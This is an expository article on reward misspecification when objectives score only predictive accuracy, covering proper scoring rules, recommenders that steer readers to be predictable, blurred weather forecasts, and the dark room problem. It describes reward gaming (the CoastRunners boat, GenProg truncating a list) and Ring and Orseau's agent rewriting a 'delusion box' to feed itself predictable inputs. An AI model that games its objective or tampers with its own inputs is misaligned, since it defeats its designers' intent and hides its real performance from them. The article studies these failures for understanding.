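# Reward misspecification when an objective scores only predictive accuracy

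## What a prediction score measures and what its designers want

A prediction score is a number that depends only on how closely predictions match what people then observe. Designers use such scores to train machine-learning systems, to rank forecasters and to reward software agents. Nobody has to grade the predictions by hand, because they can be checked against later events, such as whether a reader clicks or rain falls. But a score can improve either because the system predicts better or because what it has to predict becomes easier.

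The usual example is a news recommender, which shows each reader a list of articles and estimates which ones that reader will click. Its operators judge it by how accurate those estimates are. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that the recommender can do well by learning its readers' tastes, or by changing its readers so that their clicks are easier to predict. Inflammatory stories can attract people with extreme views and drive moderate readers away, which may raise the recommender's accuracy score. The recommender may also change what its existing readers like. Exposure to a fake news story makes people rate that story as more accurate, which presumably makes them more interested in it later.

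Most operators would call this cheating, but the objective they chose scores only accurate prediction and does not restrict how the system achieves it. Krueger and colleagues considered writing the acceptable means into the objective, but judged this intractable outside toy settings because designers would have to put a value on every strategy and side effect. Asking people for feedback does not solve the problem either, because a system can also improve its feedback by changing what people want.

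Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that algorithms which maximize clicks will learn to make people "more predictable in their clicking behaviour". Maximizing clicks is a different objective from predicting them, but the two are related because a site can show a predictable reader items that reader is likely to click. A system that optimizes only the present click gains nothing from changing what a reader will click later. But Carroll, Dragan and colleagues argued in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that training over long horizons creates a direct incentive to shift preferences so that they are easier to satisfy.

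It is hard to establish how often this happens on real platforms, partly because nearly all the popular ones keep their recommenders proprietary, as *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes. X is a partial exception. It released the code of its For You feed on January 20, 2026, as the trade outlet PPC Land reported, and the ranking model in it estimates the probability of 15 kinds of engagement, including clicks. Click prediction is therefore part of a large working feed, but the code cannot show whether the feed has made anyone more predictable. Even an operator with full access faces a problem described in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022). When a recommender keeps learning from its users, better results may mean that it has learned about them, that they have changed on their own, or that it has taught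 them to behave in ways that suit the objective.

### Basic terms

A **proxy objective** is a measurable quantity that designers optimize in place of what they want. Exam marks are a proxy for learning, and accurate click prediction is a proxy for serving readers well.

**Reward misspecification** is a gap between the written objective and the intended one, so that a high score need not mean success. In the 2024 RecSys Challenge, a yearly contest for recommender systems, the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet supplied the data and told entrants that it cared about editorial values and the effect of recommendations on the flow of news. But the contest ranked entries by how well they predicted which articles readers would click. *Recommendations for the Recommenders* (Heitz, Inel and Vrijenhoek, 2024) reports that the top three entries averaged 0.76 on the ranking measure, where random guessing earns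 0.5, while the contest's baseline recommender scored 0.57. The baseline did better on a measure of variety within a list, scoring 0.84 against 0.63 for the top three. Heitz and colleagues had some stake in the matter, because they had entered a system designed to promote diversity and it predicted clicks no better than chance. They also conceded that the variety measure may not match what people perceive as variety. Neither qualification undermines their main point that entrants had no incentive to pursue a goal that the ranking left out.

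**Reward gaming**, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, is behaviour that raises the written objective without serving the intended one. In 2016 an OpenAI system trained to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled through the same three targets instead of finishing the race. Misspecification does not always lead to gaming. The winners of the news contest did predict clicks better, which was part of what the newspaper wanted.

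A **degenerate solution** is a trivial behaviour or model that gets a top score without doing anything the designers wanted. GenProg, a program that repairs software by evolving changes to it, once had to remove the sorting errors from a list. It truncated the list, and the remaining part had no errors.

### Three common prediction scores

Suppose a recommender gives a probability *p* = 0.8 that a reader will click an article. Let *y* be 1 if the reader clicks and 0 if not. The table shows the value of each score for this forecast, using natural logarithms.

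| Score | Formula for one forecast | If the reader clicks | If the reader does not click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-choice accuracy (higher is better) | 1 if the outcome with the highest probability happens, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared error, or Brier score (lower is better) | (*p* − *y*)² | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | −log(probability given to what happened) | 0.22 | 1.61 |

An evaluator averages the chosen score over many forecasts. For a quantity such as millimetres of rain, squared error is the squared difference between the predicted and measured amounts.

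Accuracy, squared error and log loss treat confidence differently. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an event whose true probability is 0.6. Alice forecasts 0.6 and Bob forecasts 1.0. Both name the same outcome as more likely, so both have an expected accuracy of 0.6, even though Alice is exactly right and Bob is badly overconfident. The expected squared error is 0.24 for Alice and 0.40 for Bob. The expected log loss is about 0.67 for Alice and infinite for Bob, because he gave zero probability to an outcome that happens four times in ten.

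An infinite log loss can decide which forecaster ranks higher in practice. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, compared day-ahead forecasts of solar flares from several agencies. By squared error, the Korean Space Weather Agency (0.184) beat Trinity College Dublin (0.193). By log loss, Dublin scored 0.587 and the Korean agency scored infinity, because a single wrong forecast of 0 or 1 makes the average infinite. Neither ranking is a mistake, since two sound scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. For this reason, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, advise evaluators to choose a score that suits the application.

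### What makes a scoring rule proper

A proper scoring rule is one whose expected value is best when a forecaster reports its true beliefs, provided the report does not affect the outcome. "Best" means highest for a score that counts upward, and lowest for a loss. Write *S*(*P*, *Q*) for the expected loss of a forecaster who believes *Q* and reports *P*. In Waghmare and Ziegel's notation the rule is proper if

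*S*(*Q*, *Q*) ≤ *S*(*P*, *Q*) for every *P* and *Q*,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when *P* = *Q*. Under a strictly proper rule, then, any departure from honesty costs something on average.

Plausible rules can fail this test. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a weather forecaster who is paid the probability she gave to whatever happened. She believes that tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70%, cloudy with 20% and rainy with 10%. If she reports these probabilities, her expected payment is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she claims to be certain of sun, it is 0.7, so she can expect to earn more by exaggerating.

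Squared error removes the temptation to overstate a forecast. A forecaster who believes that an event has probability *q* and reports *p* expects a loss of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². The derivative with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), which is zero only at *p* = *q*, so the honest report alone gives the lowest expected loss. Scores with this property are called strictly proper, and log loss is another example. Top-choice accuracy is proper but not strictly so, because on a yes-or-no question it depends only on which side of one half the forecast falls, and a forecaster can exaggerate his confidence without lowering his expected score.

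The proof varies *p* and holds *q* fixed, so propriety protects only against misreporting, not against a forecaster that changes the event. If the news reader clicks a certain kind of story with probability 0.6, an honest forecast has an expected squared error of 0.24. If months of recommendations have pushed that probability to 0.95, an equally honest forecast has an expected squared error of about 0.05. The loss has fallen by four fifths even though the system understands her no better, because expected loss includes the event's own uncertainty as well as the forecaster's error.

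### Forecasting for people

The oldest use of prediction scores is to judge forecasts that people will act on, and here the designers want a useful forecast. Meteorologists have long known that a more accurate forecast is not always more useful. In a 1993 essay, Allan Murphy, a pioneer of forecast verification, distinguished three ways in which a forecast can be good. The World Meteorological Organization's *Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research* lists them as consistency, quality and value. Consistency is agreement with the forecaster's own best judgement, and proper scoring rules encourage it. Quality is agreement with what happened, and prediction scores measure it. Value is the benefit to someone who uses the forecast to make a decision, so measuring it requires knowing what the decision is.

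*Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (Aitken, Tippett and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example from farming. An agriculture minister checks that a leading global model has a low squared error for rainfall in her country and sends its forecasts to farmers, who want dry days for the harvest. The model has a "drizzle" bias, which researchers have observed in several of the best AI weather models: it often predicts a little rain on days that stay completely dry. Predicting a millimetre of rain on a dry day adds almost nothing to the squared error, but it can spoil the forecast for someone who needs to know whether the day will be dry. In this example, the model predicts more than twice as many wet days as occur, which leaves farmers few days on which to harvest. A score for wet against dry days would have revealed the bias. No choice of score would reveal another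 problem the paper describes, in which farmers hear "90% chance of rain" as a warning of heavy rain and pay for needless flood precautions.

A forecaster can also match a market's accuracy and still lose money. Yang and colleagues scored language models on 1,367 events from a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. OpenAI's GPT-5 had an average squared error of 0.184, about the same as the market prices' 0.187. But a trader who put a dollar on each contract that GPT-5's forecasts favoured would have got back about 94 cents per dollar. Squared error measures how close a forecast is to the outcome, while profit depends on knowing something that other traders don't.

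### Learning an internal representation

In much of modern machine learning, designers train a model to predict because they want the internal representation it builds in order to predict well, rather than the predictions themselves. A language model, for example, trains by assigning probabilities to the next word (more exactly, the next fragment of text) across an enormous body of writing, usually with log loss as its objective. Its designers want an internal representation that encodes the input in a way that captures the facts and regularities behind the text and that other tasks can use, since few people need a guess at the next word of an old web page.

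Training models to predict has worked remarkably well. Models that began with next-word prediction now write software and solve research problems in mathematics. But accurate prediction does not guarantee the representation that designers hope for. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model that accurately predicts planetary orbits, even in solar systems it has not seen. Newton got from orbits to a law of gravity, so the researchers tested whether the model had arrived at anything similar. They gave it a small amount of information about a new task, predicting the forces on the planets, and examined how it extrapolated. The force law that fitted its answers was nonsensical, so the model had evidently found some other way to predict orbits. This matters in practice because models that did better on tests of this kind also did better after further training on new tasks that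 depend on the same underlying structure.

### Rewarding an agent that acts

Prediction scores can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. The system in training, called an agent, receives an observation, takes an action, and then receives a reward, which is a number that the designers' code computes. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions, so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. The designers want competent behaviour, such as tidying a room or completing a purchase.

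Competence is easy to reward in principle, since the code can give the agent points when it completes its task, but a beginner almost never does. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) uses household chores in ALFWorld, a simulated home that the agent explores through text. A chore can take dozens of steps, and the agent gets 10 points for success and 0 for failure. If every attempt fails, they all score 0, and training has no signal for which attempts came closer.

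A common remedy is to add a smaller reward at every step for predicting the next observation. In Wang's version, the agent predicts where it will be, whether it will see any objects, and what state a container will be in, and a simple program checks these predictions against the next observation. This is a reasonable approach, because an agent that can predict what happens when it opens a drawer has learned something about drawers, which should help it with the chores.

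But unlike a weather forecaster, who cannot choose tomorrow's weather, an agent partly determines its next observation through its actions, and so affects how hard that observation is to predict. The same is true of the news recommender, which its operators score as a forecaster although it decides what its readers see.

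## Listing the ways a prediction score can rise

The expected loss has two terms, one for the uncertainty of the outcome and one for the forecast's error, and reducing either one improves the prediction score.

### Uncertainty plus error

Suppose that outcome *i* happens with probability *q*ᵢ and the system gives it probability *p*ᵢ. The expected log loss is the average of −log *p*ᵢ, with each outcome weighted by its true probability. Adding and subtracting log *q*ᵢ splits this average in two:

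−Σ *q*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ = −Σ *q*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ + Σ *q*ᵢ log(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ) = H(*q*) + KL(*q*‖*p*).

H(*q*) is the entropy of the outcomes. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities still has this much loss on average, so it measures irreducible uncertainty. It is zero when the outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. KL(*q*‖*p*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra average loss from predicting *p* when the true distribution is *q*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when *p* = *q*, which is why log loss is strictly proper.

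Squared error splits in a similar way. If a quantity *Y* has mean *μ* and the system predicts *m*, then

E(*Y* − *m*)² = Var(*Y*) + (*μ* − *m*)².

The variance measures how much the outcome scatters around its own mean, and the squared bias measures how far the prediction is from that mean. For a yes-or-no event, the sum is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². Alice and Bob's event has probability 0.6, so the variance is 0.24. Alice's loss is equal to this variance, and Bob's is 0.16 higher because he is overconfident. Switching to another proper score would not remove the uncertainty term. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, derive the same kind of split for every proper loss.

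"Irreducible" here means only that better modelling cannot reduce it. Forecasters work from some body of information, and the uncertainty that counts is what remains once they have used it. Catt (2026), in *On the Limits of Prediction*, makes this explicit by writing the expected log loss as

H(*Y*) − I(*Y*; information) + expected KL,

where H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the outcome before the forecaster looks at anything, and I, the mutual information, is how much of it the available information removes. A weather service can therefore lower its loss by improving its model or by building a new radar station, and its users would welcome both. They would be less impressed if it moved its forecasts to a place with duller weather.

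When the outcomes and the information are fixed, as they are for a language model training on a fixed collection of text, only the KL term can fall. If training succeeds, the model's loss approaches the entropy rate of the text, which is the average uncertainty per word given the preceding words. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) treats this floor as a property of the data, not the model. A larger model can get closer to the floor but can't lower it.

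When the system can affect *q*, both terms can fall. The entropy falls if the system makes outcomes more regular. The KL term can also fall without any learning, because the system can move *q* towards *p* instead of moving *p* towards *q*. For example, a recommender that wrongly estimates that a reader loves boxing can keep showing him boxing until he comes to love it.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, split a new model's loss after deployment into its loss on the existing data and the change in loss caused by deployment altering the data. A model can therefore achieve a lower loss by predicting the existing data better, which they call "learning", or by shifting the data in a favourable direction, which they call "steering". A firm that optimizes the sum can do at least as well as one that only learns because, as *Performative Power* (2022) observes, it can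 push people towards more predictable behaviour.

### Two rooms

Learning and steering can raise the score by very different amounts. For example, an agent rewarded for predicting its next observation might be able to walk between two rooms. In the lively room, it sees one of eight observations at each step, each equally likely regardless of what came before. In the still room, nothing changes.

We measure the loss in bits, using base-2 logarithms. A perfect model of the lively room loses log₂ 8 = 3 bits a step. The agent's current model gives four of the observations a probability of 20.7% each and the other four 4.3% each, so it loses about 3.4 bits a step. If the agent learns that all eight observations are equally likely, its loss falls by 0.4 bits a step. If it walks next door and learns that nothing happens there, its loss falls by 3.4 bits a step.

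| | Lively room, current model | Lively room, perfect model | Still room, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| KL divergence (bits) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected log loss (bits) | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Top-choice accuracy | 12.5% | 12.5% | 100% |

Top-choice accuracy gives the agent an even worse incentive. Any guess in the lively room is right one time in eight, so learning there doesn't improve accuracy, while walking next door raises it from 12.5% to 100%.

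Smaller improvements are harder to interpret. Suppose the loss falls from 3.4 bits to 3.0. The agent may now have a perfect model of the lively room. Or it may have moved to a room with six equally likely observations, where the entropy is about 2.6 bits, and its model may be as inaccurate as before. An auditor who sees only the score can't distinguish these cases. But if the agent can't leave the lively room or change what happens there, learning is the only way to lower its expected loss, so the auditor should find out what the agent can influence.

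### Five questions for an auditor

1. Can the system choose its inputs? An agent that must predict whatever it sees next can go where there is little to see, which is the dark room problem. Choosing inputs is harmless, though, if the agent has to predict something else that it cannot affect. Satsangi, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards*, trained a system to select sensors for tracking people in a shopping mall. Selecting a sensor does not move a shopper, so the system could predict better only by finding more informative sensors. They proved that a reward for correct predictions approximates a reward for reducing uncertainty about the target. The auditor should therefore check whether the inputs that the system chooses are also the targets it has to predict.

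2. Can it alter its sensors? Tape over a camera lens makes the lively room as predictable as the still one, though the room itself has not changed. Access to the software that records outcomes raises the same concern.

3. Can its forecast affect the outcome? When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it, so the forecast partly fulfils itself. Traffic forecasts can do the reverse, since drivers crowd onto a road that they expect to be empty.

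4. Can it change the population on which people test it? The news recommender that drives moderate readers away is one example, because the readers who stay are easier to predict. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, distinguish an app's existing users from everyone who might use it. In the worst case they analyse, the existing users behave as the app predicted while the wider population does the opposite. A test on existing users would then give a good score to a model that fails on new ones.

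5. Can it define its own targets or questions? A forecaster who picks the questions can pick easy ones, and *An IRT forecasting model* notes that a person's average squared error depends on which events that person chooses to forecast. A neural network that produces its own targets can go further and make them all the same, which is representation collapse.

Choosing easy questions can greatly improve a forecaster's score. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that someone who always reports an event's base rate *b*, its long-run frequency, has an expected squared error of *b*(1 − *b*). For events that happen 5% of the time, this is 0.0475. A perfect forecaster of coin tosses scores 0.25, which looks about five times worse. ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, corrects for this difference. According to *Agentic Forecasting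 with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), it estimates each question's difficulty from how all the forecasting methods do on it and adjusts the scores accordingly.

A "yes" to one of the five questions shows that the system has an opportunity, but the auditor still has to find out whether the system took it. Outcomes can also become easier to predict on their own, as when a calm month follows a stormy one. Designers sometimes have good reason to change the target, too. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) examines business tasks in which part of the uncertainty comes from subjective judgement. It concludes that if that part alone exceeds the loss a firm can accept, no larger model will help, and the firm should redefine the task so that people handle the subjective part.

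### What can still go wrong with fixed data

If the answer to all five questions is no, the system cannot make its task easier, so a lower expected loss means its predictions fit the data better, though they may still be useless or right for the wrong reasons.

The simplest failure is a program that scores well while ignoring its inputs. Suppose 1% of card payments are fraudulent. A program that labels every payment honest is 99% accurate and catches no fraud. If it gives fraud a probability of zero, its log loss is infinite. But a program that gives every payment a 1% chance of fraud has a squared error of 0.0099 and a log loss of about 0.056 (using natural logarithms). Both losses are low almost entirely because fraud is rare.

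The second program is also perfectly calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 1% chance happen 1% of the time, so calibration does not prevent this failure. In an example from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, an event has probability 0.9 in half of all cases and 0.1 in the other half, and the forecaster can see which half a case belongs to. Always forecasting 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and has a squared error of 0.25. Of this, 0.16 comes from ignoring the visible difference between the cases, and 0.09 comes from uncertainty that remains when the forecaster uses it. Recalibrating the forecasts would not remove any of the 0.16.

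A constant forecast can nevertheless be hard to beat. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tests AI models on simulated worlds, so it can remove the irreducible part of the squared error and score the rest, the excess error. On 750 questions about the strategy game Freeciv, chosen so that the answers were neither nearly certain nor nearly impossible, 24 models had an average excess error of 0.141. That figure is hard to judge on its own, but forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.075. The selection of questions somewhat favoured the constant forecast, which still had the lower error, 0.096 against 0.143, when the questions were weighted to correct for this.

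Forecasters can also do well in a contest by being bolder than their beliefs justify. Paleka and colleagues imagine a benchmark created in 2023, when the US presidential race looks like a toss-up, with many questions about American politics in 2025. A forecaster who assumes that one candidate will win, and answers every other question on that assumption, has an even chance of an outstanding or a terrible score. Under a proper scoring rule, this strategy scores worse on average than reporting honest probabilities, but it has a much better chance of coming first.

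### Blurred weather

Squared error creates a subtler problem when a system must give a single prediction of an uncertain outcome. Suppose a storm of strength 1 will hit one of two towns, with equal probability. A forecast that puts the whole storm in one town has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong, because a wrong forecast misses the storm in one town and predicts a nonexistent one in the other. Its expected error is therefore 1. A forecast that puts half a storm in each town always has an error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The second forecast has half the expected error of the first, even though the weather it describes will certainly not happen.

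A forecast that misplaces a storm is penalized both where the storm was predicted and where it occurred, which meteorologists call the double penalty. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, worked out how this affects training. Let the true quantity have a standard deviation of 1, and let the forecast have standard deviation *σ* and correlation *ρ* with the truth. The expected squared error is *σ*² + 1 − 2*σρ*, which is lowest at *σ* = *ρ*. If the correlation is 0.5, a forecast that varies as much as the real weather has an error of 1. Halving its variation cuts the error to 0.75, even though its correlation with the weather is unchanged.

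Subich and colleagues found this effect in GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind. In its five-day forecasts, its effective resolution, roughly the smallest scale on which the forecasts vary realistically, was about 1,250 km. After they trained it further with a loss that scores the amount of variation separately from its position, its effective resolution fell to about 160 km. Both versions forecast Hurricane Ian's position to within about 125 km five days ahead, but the original made the storm unrealistically weak. Across the tropical cyclones of summer 2022, the two versions predicted position equally well, and the retrained version predicted strength better.

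Squared error penalizes position errors most heavily for small storms, because a small error can put the whole storm in the wrong place. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) calculates that the penalty for a 50 km displacement is well over a thousand times as large for a storm system as for a planetary-scale wave. Training on squared error therefore tends to erase local extremes, which are often what people most need a forecast to warn them about.

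Recent models still have this problem. Chappell, Arana and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models*, trained versions of a Met Office and Alan Turing Institute model that forecasts British weather on a 1.5 km grid. The versions differed mainly in their training loss. The one trained on squared error generally had slightly lower error at weather stations, particularly for rain. But in a case from October 2023 it spread weak rain over a wide area where radar showed concentrated bands. A version whose loss compared the patterns at several scales produced sharper rain and a more realistic range of intensities, although every version underestimated the heaviest falls. In earlier work on the same family of models, *FastNet* (2025) reports that a loss designed to preserve fine detail raised the usual error measure by only a few percent,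 but anyone ranking the models by that measure would still have chosen the blurred one.

The blurred forecast is a good estimate of the average, which may suit someone who needs the expected rainfall over a large area. It misleads people who read it as a picture of tomorrow's weather. A forecast that gave the probability of a storm in each town would avoid this problem, but training on squared error with a single output does not produce one.

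### Cues that predict without understanding

A system can also predict well by relying on cues that have little to do with the skill its designers want to measure. For example, economists use language models to read central-bank statements for signs of where the economy is heading. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) points out that a model trained on commentary from 2021 and 2022 can recall that inflation rose instead of inferring it from a 2021 Federal Reserve statement. Its accuracy on old statements is then weak evidence of how well it would read a new one.

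Even a model with no memory of an event may be able to deduce the answer from the fact that the question is being asked. Paleka and colleagues give the example of someone asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, as this question might later be used in a test. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the test is in 2025 and that the answer is already known can deduce that it is "no". In one published set of test questions, at least 3.8% had resolved early in this way and so required no forecasting. In another, at least 10% were trivial for a forecaster who knew that they had resolved by the cutoff date.

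Questions written from later news reports reveal even more about their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a specific block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask this unless a body had been found there. On yes-or-no questions from one dataset of this kind, Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could exceed 80% accuracy by using such shortcuts.

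These systems do reduce the KL term of the decomposition on the test data, where the cue carries information about the answer. But *q* describes the test data, which differ from the questions people will ask when they use the forecasts. Someone who asks about next year's inflation or next month's crimes does not yet know the answer, so the wording of the question cannot reveal it.

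## Checking whether an agent can make its own inputs predictable

Unlike a forecaster with fixed data, an agent can choose or alter what it must predict. In theory, an ideal predictor with control over its inputs will make them predictable. Yet researchers have trained agents to play games well by rewarding them for predictable inputs, because those games stay predictable only if the agent plays well.

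### The prediction-seeking agent

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what highly intelligent agents with various goals would do if they could tamper with their own inputs. Their agents are mathematical idealizations. Each considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, weights them by prior probability, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No computer could run such an agent, but studying one can show what a goal leads to when an agent pursues it as well as possible.

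The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation and 0 otherwise. It predicts the observation it considers most likely and chooses actions to maximize the number of correct predictions over a fixed number of future steps.

Ring and Orseau then give the agent a "delusion box", a program that converts each observation from the world into the one the agent receives. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged, but the agent can rewrite the program at any step. The box represents any way a real agent might tamper with its sensors.

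Their argument that the agent will use the box goes roughly as follows.

1. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining environments, by weight. This is easiest to see with two possible observations, since the agent predicts the one that most of the weight favours, and an error eliminates that majority. The agent therefore makes few errors before it settles on something with a high prior probability, and many before it settles on something with a low one.
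2. The true environment is only one of many that contain a delusion box, so these environments as a group have a higher prior probability than the true one alone. Suppose the group has a weight of 1/16 and the true environment has a weight of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The agent then makes about 4 errors before it becomes confident that there is a box, and about 1,000 before it has worked out everything else about the world.
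3. Once the agent believes that there is a box, it programs the box to output a sequence that it can predict. This blocks all observations from the real world, which could only cause errors.

An agent in the lively room would gain as much accuracy by setting the box to show a blank screen as by walking next door to the still room.

Ring and Orseau present their claims as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems with proofs, although they give proofs where they can. The second step is the least rigorous. A world with a box looks exactly like the same world without one until the agent tries the box, so ordinary prediction errors may not reveal it. They therefore assume that the agent has already explored enough to consider a box as likely as the argument requires. They conclude that an agent whose only goal is to predict its inputs will use an easy way to control them if it has found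 one. The argument does not establish whether a real system would find one during training.

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can use the delusion box to set the reward to the maximum and leave the rest of its view intact. The prediction-seeking agent has to replace everything that varies, so it can no longer observe the world. This is dangerous if something in the world can damage the agent's code. Ring and Orseau call this a "cruel dilemma", because the agent needs information about threats to survive and keep scoring, but gathering that information means making prediction errors. They suspect that the agent would find the box appealing anyway.

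Ring and Orseau contrast this agent with a knowledge-seeking agent, whose utility rises as the total weight of the environments that still fit its observations falls. It gains most from observations that rule out a lot of this weight, so it looks for things it cannot predict. It learns nothing about the outside world from a box it has programmed itself. With the weights above, an agent that relied on the box could never reduce the remaining weight below 1/16, while one that studied the real world could reduce it towards 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰. Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent will not consistently use the box. Their argument covers only an agent that plans with full knowledge of the true environment, but they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. A practical agent that sought surprise could get stuck on random noise, which is known as the noisy TV problem, but it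 would have no reason to make its own inputs predictable.

### The dark room problem

An agent can make its inputs predictable without a delusion box by going somewhere dull. This possibility has caused a long dispute in neuroscience and philosophy, because one influential theory holds that brains work to reduce surprise.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds that organisms perceive, learn and act to minimize free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than surprise and that, unlike surprise, an organism can estimate. Predictive processing, a related family of theories, holds that the mind's core aim is to minimize errors in predicting its experiences. Critics ask why, in that case, animals do not find a dark, silent room and stay there. People would find a few hours in such a room boring and a few weeks unbearable.

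*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is a conversation about this question between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Thornton argues that the free-energy theory faces a dilemma, because an observation is surprising only relative to a model that gives it a probability. If an organism can have any model at all, almost any behaviour reduces surprise under some model, and the theory is true by definition. If the probabilities are just the frequencies of raw sensory data, the theory has content, but it implies that animals should head for the nearest dark room.

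Friston replies that the dark room problem confuses the entropy of an organism's sensations, H(*s*), with their average surprise under the organism's model *m*, which he writes as H(*s*|*m*). A dark room has a low H(*s*), but an animal whose model leads it to expect a rich and changing world will find the room surprising and leave. Some cave-dwelling species live in the dark, and their models fit it. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) adds that natural selection can supply such expectations, for example an aversion to dehydration, and calls the problem a "misapprehension" about the meaning of surprise.

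Splitting log loss into entropy and KL divergence shows both the merit and the limit of this reply. In the dark room the entropy is zero, but the KL term is large if the agent expects something else. Suppose an agent's model gives darkness a probability of 1%, as if it had seen darkness once in 100 observations. Its loss on the first step in the dark is 6.6 bits, compared with 3.4 bits in the lively room, so leaving would lower its loss. But if the agent updates its model by counting what it sees, the probability of darkness rises to 10% after ten steps in the dark. The loss on another dark step is then 3.3 bits, compared with about 3.6 in the lively room. If the agent stays for 1,000 steps, its total loss is about 475 bits, while a perfect model of the lively room would lose about 3,000.

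Built-in expectations keep a far-sighted agent from staying in a dark, predictable room only if the agent cannot unlearn them. Animals may have expectations like that, but a machine-learning model that trains on prediction error is likely to lose them, since training changes its expectations to fit whatever it observes.

Thornton's most useful example for designers is four camera robots meant to film a football match. They all minimize surprise but assign probabilities differently. Each sees a blob of pink pixels in the corner of the picture.

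- MIN1 bases its probabilities on light and three-dimensional shapes. It moves about to get a sharper view of the blob's edge and crashes into a barrier.
- MIN2 bases them on the statistics of the image. It finds blobs perfectly normal and does nothing.
- MIN3 bases them on the texture of neighbouring pixels. It finds plain pink improbable and wanders off until it discovers a tartan flag in a back room.
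- MIN4 understands the world much as people do. It recognizes a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

None of the robots films the match. Friston answers that only one robot will have the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or a designer would select that one. Clark thinks that selection would limit the choice of model, but doubts that it would explain every important feature of a mind. Thornton's point applies to engineers whichever of them is right. The instruction "minimize surprise" does not specify a behaviour until someone has chosen what the agent observes and how it assigns probabilities, and those choices can affect the behaviour more than the instruction does.

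### Do built-in expectations explain too much?

Sun and Firestone reopened the debate in 2020 with *The Dark Room Problem*. They first reject the obvious reply that hunger would drive an agent out of the room, because hunger in a dark room is highly predictable. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who imagines lying with his eyes shut and correctly predicting that he will get hungrier and hungrier and then die. If only prediction error counts, an agent that accurately predicts its own starvation has no reason to get up.

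Sun and Firestone accept that Friston's reply solves the problem in one sense, because an agent that expects not to linger in dark rooms can reduce its error by leaving. But they think this solution may leave the theory without content. They compare it with B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves and play music alone, although nobody rewards them for it. Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves, and Chomsky objected that this kind of explanation fits any behaviour. Similarly, "we dance because we predict that we won't stay still" is either false or too accommodating to explain anything.

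They also note that a thirsty agent that predicts it will drink can remove the error either by drinking or by changing its prediction, which is often easier. One could stipulate that some predictions can't be revised, but people do stop expecting to drink when the water is unsafe or when they are fasting. The rule would need an exception for each such case, and after enough exceptions it would only describe what people do.

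Two replies appeared the same year. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue that useful predictions have to be optimistic. A body expects adequate glucose even during a famine, and the resulting prediction error drives it to look for food. They argue that the brain either acts to make a prediction true or revises it, depending on how much confidence it has in that prediction. A hunger striker's brain temporarily has more confidence in social or ideological expectations than in the expectation of being fed. They say the theory makes testable claims once researchers specify the organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations.

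Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, respond by adding an intravenous drip and a thermostat to the dark room. This "Homeostatic Room" would satisfy every bodily expectation, yet people would presumably still want to leave. If they leave because they optimistically expect hikes and the company of friends, then "optimistic" just means that they predict what they want, and the theory still relies on the desires it was supposed to replace. Pessimistic predictions are also a problem for the theory. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may ask friends to keep an eye on him, but if he acted to fulfil his predictions, he would drink more.

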